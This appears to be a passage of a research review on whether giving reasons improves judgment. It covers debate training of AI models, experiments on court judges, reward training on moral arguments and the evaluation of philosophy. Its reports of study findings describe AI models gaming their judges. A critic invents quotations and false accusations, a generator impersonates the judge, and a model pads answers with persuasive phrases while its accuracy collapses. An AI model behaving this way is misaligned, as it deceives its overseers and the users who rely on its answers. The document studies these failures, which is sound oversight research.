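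In early experiments, the critiques grew much longer, and because the judge was biased towards long texts, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted reward for going over. This kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

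With the limits in place, the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%. The same kind of model peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, when trained against the judge with no critic, and at 77.3% when rewarded using the answer key. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with the answer key.

The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the generator's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

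The baseline generator learned crude tricks. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear when a critic was present, although the generator still took unjustified shortcuts.

Training did not make the critic honest, however. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because attacking them earned more reward. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply made its answers nearly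 as accurate with this weaker judge as with the standard one, even though its replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations. Debate can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while making the arguments about them less honest.

The two-point advantage in peak accuracy is small, and there were only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The statistical test also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic kept the judge reliable. When the judge saw two competing solutions without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

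According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up and also saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy. The model could already solve nearly all of them, so the experimenters had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the game until they limited its word count, so both studies suggest that critics will exploit a judge if they can.

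It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than the baseline. They cite a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. That study simulated training by choosing the best of many outputs, which may explain the difference.

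### When an opponent helps the judge

Persuasion is most likely to lead a judge to the truth when both sides have an advocate, the opponent of a wrong answer can find the flaw, and the judge can understand and use the objection. The AI prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment had no opponent, so nobody challenged its fabrications.

Elasky and colleagues studied how much the abilities of the critic and the judge matter, without training any models. A stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy of it acted as critic and decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, then judged the answer. The table gives results from a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), also by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The macro-F1 score gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything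 scores badly.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solver also defends it | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
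| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On mathematics, all three judges did worse when the solver defended its solution than when they saw the solution alone. More justification from one side made them accept more wrong answers.

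Elasky and colleagues report that judges did better with debate than with a solver defending its own work in five of the eight pairings. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate clearly helped in only four. In the fifth, GPT-OSS on mathematics, it only undid the harm of the one-sided defence. When debate did help on code and logic, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed, so the critic had made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just stricter.

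On code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The GPT-OSS judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to just summarise what the critic had said.

Even the judges that benefited may have been deferring to the critic more than checking it. On the code problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (how many cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting the verdict of a better-informed critic.

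Deferring to the critic works when the critic is trying to be accurate, as these critics were. In the comments on the post, another researcher objected that because the critic could agree with the solver, the setup was a more elaborate grading system and not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. A judge who defers would do much worse with a critic like Kenton and colleagues', which was rewarded more whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one.

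Replies after the first critique added almost nothing in these experiments, although a reply did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. A reply may be needed only when the critic is bluffing and the judge needs help to see it.

Kenton and colleagues also studied a critic that knew more than it could convey to a weaker judge. They trained it using the answer key, with two different rewards. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge seldom changed them.

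## People who must give reasons: court judges and experimental subjects

Many legal systems expect court judges to explain important decisions, partly in the hope that having to do so will improve them. But courts don't explain every decision. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, notes that the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions in its 2006 term and decided only 73 cases with full opinions. Courts also typically forbid jurors to explain their verdicts.

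### How writing might discipline a decision

Schauer, who had also defended reason-giving in the 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, argues that a reason nearly always covers more than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason commits itself, at least presumptively, to following that reason in similar cases. This should discourage courts from giving a reason merely because it is convenient, since it will later help parties they don't want to help.

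The commitment does not always hold. In 1948 the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property deeds that excluded buyers by race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. Taken literally, that reasoning would also cover a discriminatory will or a shop owner who used trespass law to keep out Black customers, but the Court was unwilling to go that far in later cases.

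Writing may also expose a bad decision before anyone else sees it. Court judges say "it won't write" when they find they can't justify on paper a result that seemed right. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that writing usually improves a decision or leaves it unchanged, but may harm judgments that depend on many facts and are hard to put into words.

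### The sceptical reply

The Legal Realists, an American movement of the early twentieth century, thought court judges usually sense the right outcome first and then look for law to support it. If so, a judicial opinion is an after-the-fact explanation. Schauer reports that lawyers still disagree about how often this happens, but that nearly all accept that opinions make discretionary choices look as if the law compelled them.

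Some philosophers reply that the origin of a decision doesn't matter. Oldfather describes Martin Golding's analogy with the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by a fire. How he got the idea has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring. For Golding, a judicial opinion tests a decision much as an experiment tests a hypothesis, so a decision that began as a hunch or a prejudice can still be justified if the stated reasons establish it.

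But this test works only if the law rules out some outcomes. Oldfather points out that different lines of authority often support opposite results. A court judge can then write a respectable opinion for either side, and a reader can't tell from the opinion whether the decision was right. If something other than the stated reasons is driving the court's decisions, those reasons also do little to help people predict the next one.

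In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) argues that court judges have a duty to give sincere justifications. This is close to asking for faithful explanations. Critics answer that too much candour could threaten the courts' legitimacy and produce more divided opinions.

### What accountability does to thinking

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself accountability, and have tested how it affects thinking. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. They promised some participants confidentiality and told the rest that they would have to explain their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Participants wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a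 position.

People who knew the listener's views moved their own positions closer to those views. Those who didn't know them thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed to a position used most of their effort to defend it.

The researchers scored complexity by how many considerations people recognised and how well they connected them. One participant called capital punishment barbaric, could not understand why anyone disagreed, and received the lowest score. Another, torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, scored higher. A higher score doesn't make a conclusion more likely to be right, and these questions have no established correct answers. But Tetlock and colleagues cite other experiments in which accountability reduced known errors, such as overconfidence when predicting how other people would behave.

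They also cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which accountability made people more stubborn. Decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. Accountability helps when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. Having to explain a decision they have already made encourages people to defend themselves. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US officials, Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

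Professionals can also distort their work when they know what their audience prefers. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied advertising staff in a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their audience would accept over what was most accurate. Training a language model on approval creates a similar situation.

### Reasons before the verdict and after it

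Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the effect of written reasons on 145 Chinese court judges attending a training college. In one case, three men rob a woman and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them in her car and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men dies. The court judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence and, if so, her sentence. Some also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. The bribe was irrelevant to self-defence and would be tried separately.

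The second case was a theft. Some court judges read that the thief had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. In both cases, Liu randomly assigned the court judges to decide immediately, after writing reasons, or after waiting one minute. The table gives average sentences in years.

| Procedure | Robbery case, no bribe | Robbery case, bribe | Added by the bribe (irrelevant) | Added by the earlier theft (relevant) |
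|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Writing reasons first removed about three quarters of the bribe's effect but barely changed the effect of the earlier theft. So the court judges who wrote first seem to have separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones better, rather than just becoming more lenient.

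The evidence is weak, though. Each group had only about 24 court judges, and the reduction in the bribe's effect was significant only at the 10% level. The bribe did not significantly change the share of guilty verdicts under any procedure. Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may have come from having time to think.

In another of Liu's experiments, some court judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict and others wrote them after. In the case they judged, a poor man had injured someone with his motorcycle while rushing his wife, who was in labour, to hospital. The law called for full compensation, which he could not easily afford. Full compensation was the verdict of 24 of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave their verdict first. Those who gave their verdict first were also more confident (69% compared with 56%),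 and Liu suspects that they had talked themselves into their decisions.

Liu's study is the closest human parallel to the difference between a chain of thought and an after-the-fact explanation, and the effect was large. But Liu chose a close case, so the result shows that writing first made court judges follow the legal rule more often, not necessarily that it made them decide more justly.

In a later version of the work, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) also tested the effect of court judges leaving the reasons to someone else, as they do when law clerks draft their opinions. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases.

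### What biased decisions look like on paper

Writing reasons first may reduce bias, but any remaining bias can be hard to see. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced Chinese court judges, then examined how the court judges justified their decisions. They used ordinary legal methods: they interpreted legal standards to suit the outcome, asserted or denied that a law applied or that one event caused another, and drew different conclusions from the facts. In the robbery case, for example, a court judge who disliked the woman for taking a bribe could write that she should have foreseen the death, without revealing the prejudice.

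Liu describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. Court judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character and discussed precedent and policy instead. Similarly, language models often leave a planted hint out of their explanations even when it influenced their answers. The court judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing the reasons first would have helped.

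Legal training does not reliably prevent court judges from deciding cases on sympathy rather than law. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 US federal court judges and 91 law students. The court judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy but not on the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. Experiments on students may therefore be a poor guide to how court judges behave.

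Limiting which reasons count may help more than just asking for reasons. Katz (2025) tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy swayed them less when they had to follow a rule's plain meaning than when they considered its purpose or policy. This fits Oldfather's objection, since permitting fewer reasons leaves a biased reader of the law fewer ways to justify a preferred outcome. But such limits would also prevent exceptions when people sympathize because of a real injustice.

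### Lazy authors and demanding readers

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and evaluate their arguments. They expect people to be lazy and one-sided when producing reasons for their own views, but much more demanding when judging other people's reasons.

In a 2016 study, Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to justify their answers to logic problems, then showed them some of their own arguments as if another person had written them. Among participants who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when the answer was wrong. These participants were therefore better at telling good arguments from bad ones when reading them than when writing them. If the same is true of judges, much of the value of a judicial opinion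 would come from the people who read it critically.

A serious objection is that readers are also biased when they care about the conclusion. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and their views moved further apart. Mercier and Sperber's defenders can reply that these readers were also building a case for their own side, but readers of a judgment, or of a model's answer to a disputed question, often do that too.

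Logic problems are also easier to check than many factual claims. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance at judging such claims.

### Which features of a court might help

*Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) reports an experiment with 48 court judges in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In past surveys, most judges had said that precedent played at most a marginal role. In the experiment, it seemed to have a significant influence. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but they rarely mentioned the precedents in their written reasons. The study didn't test whether precedents lead to better decisions or whether judges stick to reasons they have given themselves.

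Liu told some of 52 court judges that law students would read and discuss their anonymized decisions. This made no detectable difference. Liu thinks the prospect may have been too weak to matter. Anonymous publication also means that judges don't suffer personally for a bad argument.

In Sweden, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked 239 professional and 372 lay court judges how much an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons on both sides slightly reduced bias among the professionals but not among the lay judges. Bias was already low, which left little room for improvement. There was also no opposing lawyer with an incentive to find the best objection, a condition that the debate experiments with AI models come closer to testing.

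A higher court can correct mistakes, but the prospect of review can also discourage court judges from explaining their decisions fully. In June 2018, China's Supreme People's Court told court judges to give fuller explanations. According to the China Justice Observer, some had been writing little because a detailed judgment makes errors easier to find on appeal. Tetlock and colleagues also saw people conform when they knew their audience's views, and a court judge may know what the higher court prefers.

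A judge who disagrees with the majority has heard the same case, knows the law and can publish a dissent beside the majority's reasons. None of the experiments described here let a colleague dissent or a higher court overturn the result, so they provide no direct evidence that either practice improves decisions. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that both would help, because in both cases someone other than the writer reads the reasons.

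## Moral and philosophical arguments without an answer key

The court judges in Liu's experiments had a legal rule to follow, so Liu could tell when sympathy had made them depart from it. Moral dilemmas have no rule that everyone accepts, but developers can still reward a model for arguing well about them, hoping that learning to argue better will also make it judge better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether it does.

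### A tournament of moral arguments

The dilemmas came from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model read the novels and wrote out each dilemma as facts and two duties, in words and in logical notation. A logic program kept a dilemma only if a person could fulfil either duty but not both. For example, a man with no money and no legal way to get food has a starving child to feed. One duty requires him to take a loaf of bread, and the other forbids it. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The program can't represent one duty outweighing another, so it can confirm that the duties conflict but can't determine how to resolve the conflict.

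The model being trained was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4 billion parameters. It had to resolve each dilemma five times, each time strictly according to a different ethical theory: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. It wrote eight answers to each of the resulting 780 prompts, each with hidden reasoning followed by a visible argument and recommendation.

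The same model then judged the answers, comparing all 28 possible pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per prompt. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises are acceptable and whether the argument rebuts likely objections, and it chose the argument that was better overall. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

A statistical model turned these results into a strength, s, for each answer. It assumes that answer i beats answer j with probability

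e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν is 1.5 and two answers are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. An answer's reward was its strength, adjusted to penalise answers that were longer than the others for the same prompt. Training made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average of the other seven. Only the visible text received this training signal.

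Because the judge's preferences set the reward, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked the judge against crowdworkers' ratings of 15,000 pairs of short arguments. For about two thirds of the pairs, the judge chose the same argument regardless of which was presented first, and 78.5% of those choices matched the crowd's. Agreement was 93.3% where people strongly preferred one argument and 55.0% where they barely preferred one. A judge with 31 billion parameters matched the crowd about as often (80.4%), but it chose the same argument in both orders for all but 10.7% of pairs.

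This shows that the judge roughly shares the crowd's taste in arguments, but not that either can tell arguments for true conclusions from arguments for false ones. A further comparison with three experts tested only the larger judge, which did not supply the reward. Nobody rated the arguments the model wrote during training, so the experiment can't show whether they became more convincing to people.

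### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The model answered every dilemma twice, and its style changed between rounds. In an early answer about state executions, it drew on Kant's theory and wrote that a being has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent". In a later answer to the same prompt, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". Its use of "must" and "should" rose by 24% to 49%, depending on the ethical theory, while "because", "although" and "even if" became rarer. Of the features the researchers measured, the judge rewarded "must" and "should" the most.

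The answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compared the lengths of the eight answers to each prompt, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on new material. They compared it with the untrained model, which they prompted with four example answers chosen to discourage the faults they were measuring.

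| What the model did | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Hedged its advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no matching test |

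The first row covers 680 scenarios with no obvious right choice. The next three rows come from 1,391 posts in which people ask for advice about everyday conflicts. The model received each story from both sides. If it tells both parties they are right, its answers don't reflect a judgment about the conflict. Accepting the framing means taking the user's assumptions for granted. For example, someone who asks how to make a sister apologise assumes the sister is at fault. The fable test offered five possible morals for each of 709 fables, so guessing would score 20%.

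Training made the model's verdicts steadier and its advice more direct. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted more of what users assumed, and got slightly worse at the fables. The steadiness also didn't extend to comparing other people's arguments, where their order changed the trained model's choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the nearest available premise, the one in the user's question, but they did not test this explanation. The training prompts may also have contributed, since the model had to argue strictly within an assigned theory and was never rewarded for questioning it.

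The untrained model's results show that steady verdicts are easy to produce. Giving it four examples reduced changes of verdict more than training did, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. With four randomly chosen examples, changes of verdict fell to 4.3%, but acceptance of the framing reached 81.4%.

The researchers repeated the training twice, once with invented dilemmas instead of those from the novels and once with the hidden reasoning included. Both versions gained about as much steadiness as the original and sided with the narrator about four points more often than it did. Including the hidden reasoning recovered about two of the three points lost on the fable score, which still stayed below its starting level.

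This is a single experiment on one small model, with each version trained only once. The model judged itself, so a separate judge might not have rewarded the same style. The figures for framing are also the model's own scores. Under the larger judge, acceptance rose from 54.3% to 58.6% after training, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

The fables are a weak test of moral judgment. Each has a single approved moral, and choosing it requires understanding the story, not knowing what someone ought to do. Accepting a user's framing is not always a mistake either, since the sister is sometimes at fault. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewarding arguments can fail to improve judgment than that doing so makes judgment worse.

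### Can models recognise a good argument?

A more capable judge might have rewarded better arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test of whether models can judge arguments about what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody has access to the right answers to these questions or an accepted method of finding them, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments.

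Their approach assumes that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism may never agree on whether it is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the supporter was only defending the theory for finite cases.

The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated the critiques from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central the disputed point is, how successful the attack is and whether its claims are correct, and gave an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and the other five rated between 25 and 211 each.

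One of the texts claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 overall, because that premise only reports what she believes, and people can accept it without accepting any obligation. Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people should do whatever she thinks they should. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its insight.

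Cooper and colleagues ranked the models by how well they ordered critiques of the same text. A model that preferred the worse of two critiques lost the difference between their human scores, such as 0.7 points for critiques scored 0.9 and 0.2. GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o lost an average of 0.146, and random guessing lost 0.173. Newer and larger models generally did better than others from the same company.

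Turning on reasoning made little difference. In ten comparisons of similar models with and without it, reasoning helped slightly in six, hurt slightly in three and changed nothing in one. The researchers suspect that training in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. *ArgBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, also found that judging argument quality was the hardest of five argument skills for models and improved least with model size.

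The 2025 rankings may overstate how well models understand the arguments. The critiques written by models were mostly weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognising a style of writing. A model that did this would also be a poor judge to use in training.

The six raters also tested their agreement on 52 critiques, although two of them rated only some. They scored the critiques separately and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. Most of the earlier ones had come from reading the texts differently or expecting different amounts of detail. On one critique, raters closely agreed about its strength but held opposite views about its conclusion.

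Some ratings still depended on the wider dispute. The argument in one text is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find that view intuitive, but it has well-known problems, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much those problems should count against the critique. Four of the six raters were also authors of the paper, and another group might have agreed less.

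### Judging research proposals

Raters initially agreed much less about proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten researchers to rate 135 model-written proposals. Each proposal received independent scores from 1 to 5 from four of the researchers, who then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, so discussion alone did not improve it. But when only revised judgments made with strong confidence were counted, researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other agreed 68% of the time.

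The researchers analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% to different views about how much importance, novelty or feasibility should count.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. The lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time.

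More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

Models do much better when experiments can score their work. On eight AI research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts while using less than half the computing time for experiments. Experiments could also settle many disagreements about safety proposals, but not a dispute about whether keeping a promise matters more than preventing suffering.

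### Validity, consistency and agreement

A program can check whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, and so are many pairs of arguments for opposite conclusions. For example, one person reasons that causing animals to suffer for pleasure is wrong, that eating factory-farmed meat does this, and that eating it is therefore wrong. Another accepts the second premise, is sure that eating such meat is not wrong, and concludes that the first premise must be false. A reward for validity would remove bad inferences, but it would not stop the model from selecting premises to fit a conclusion.

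Consistency checks can reveal errors without an answer key. If every scenario has one right verdict, then a model that changes its verdict when the options swap places has given at least one wrong answer out of two. The rate of changed verdicts was 14.3% before training and 6.6% afterwards, so at least 7% of the answers were wrong before training and at least 3% afterwards. These are only minimums, because a model that gave the wrong verdict every time, whatever the order, would be perfectly consistent.

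Agreement among experts is harder to interpret. Imagine two experts who independently choose the better of two options with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

Confident researchers agreed 68% of the time after discussion. That rate is consistent with experts who are right 80% of the time (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68), but also with experts who are wrong 80% of the time. In mathematics or weather forecasting, a record of past successes rules out the possibility that the experts are usually wrong. Moral philosophers have no comparable record, because nobody can look up how often their conclusions were true.

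The formula also assumes the experts make their mistakes independently. People who had the same teachers or read the same books may share a mistaken premise, so even agreement near 100% might not be evidence of accuracy. Discussion can correct misreadings but also spread one person's error to another.

Expert opinion is even less useful as an answer key when experts are evenly divided. If half accept a conclusion and half reject it, half are wrong, so on that question their expertise has made them no more reliable than a coin toss. Training a model on one side's ratings teaches it that side's view. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs that a confident researcher scored far apart, which raises agreement but may leave out the disputed questions on which people most need help.

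Agreement about an argument's strength is more informative when it comes from people who reject each other's conclusions. If an opponent of utilitarianism admits that an argument for it is strong, they are probably not doing so because they like the conclusion. Such ratings could teach a model to avoid irrelevant objections and faulty inferences. But they would not show which conclusion is true, because a long-running dispute usually has strong arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Cooper and colleagues expect better ratings of arguments to help people reach better conclusions, mainly because people already use arguments for that purpose, but they did not test this.

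## Ways to make philosophical justifications depend on truth

### Whether plausibility can be a training target

If nobody can check a philosophical conclusion, developers might reward a model for conclusions that thoughtful people find plausible. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy on internet forums, thinks this would give little assurance of reaching the truth, because people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible philosophies plausible, depending on the path they take. His examples are analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers. Dai would rather train the model in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to check for errors.

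A test can lose its value once a model trains on it, because the model may learn to remove readers' doubts without removing the errors.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw this happen on questions with known answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using the model itself as the judge. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to "yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as if the model had trained on the answer key. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to pad its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different judges did not prevent the collapse.

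Plausibility was therefore a good target only at first, and checking answers against the key showed when it became a bad one. Moral philosophy has no answer key, so someone training a model on it would see only the rising reward.

One reply to Dai is that nobody can avoid relying on plausibility. Imitating human philosophers, checking for consistency and thinking alone all involve keeping ideas that seem good. But a person thinking alone is about as good at judging ideas as at proposing them. The danger is greater when a model is much better at producing arguments than its judge is at assessing them.

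How well models can be trained to do philosophy depends largely on whether people can recognise good philosophy. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, argues that recognising it is easier than producing it. Most readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent moral philosopher without being able to write like him. The post proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, the improved models grade the next generation, and so on.

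Dai is less confident that people recognise good philosophy, and gives Newcomb's problem as an example. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, which Dai considers a mistake. They could equally say that taking one box is a mistake, so the example persuades only someone who already has a view on the answer.

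Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The ladder might fail because the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case higher grades would not lead to a single view. If different models converged on one view, that would be some evidence that they had found the truth, but they might also have inherited the same mistakes from human writing.

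Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), is hopeful for other reasons. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects advanced AIs to become capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection. The harder task is to make them disposed to do it, which is also difficult in other research that people can't easily check. Ethics may be harder still, because moral philosophers, unlike forecasters, never learn from events whether they were right.

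Carlsmith also allows that some questions, such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. If so, what people would endorse after careful reflection is the goal itself, not just evidence of it. Even then, rewarding readers' immediate approval could miss the goal. An advanced AI might be able to predict which wording of a question will lead people to one answer and which will lead them to the opposite. Their answers would then be weak evidence of what they would endorse on reflection.

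Dai's plan requires an independent reason to trust the model. A proposal by Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog describes, might provide one. Developers would build several AIs that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test these AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the ones that did best about philosophy.

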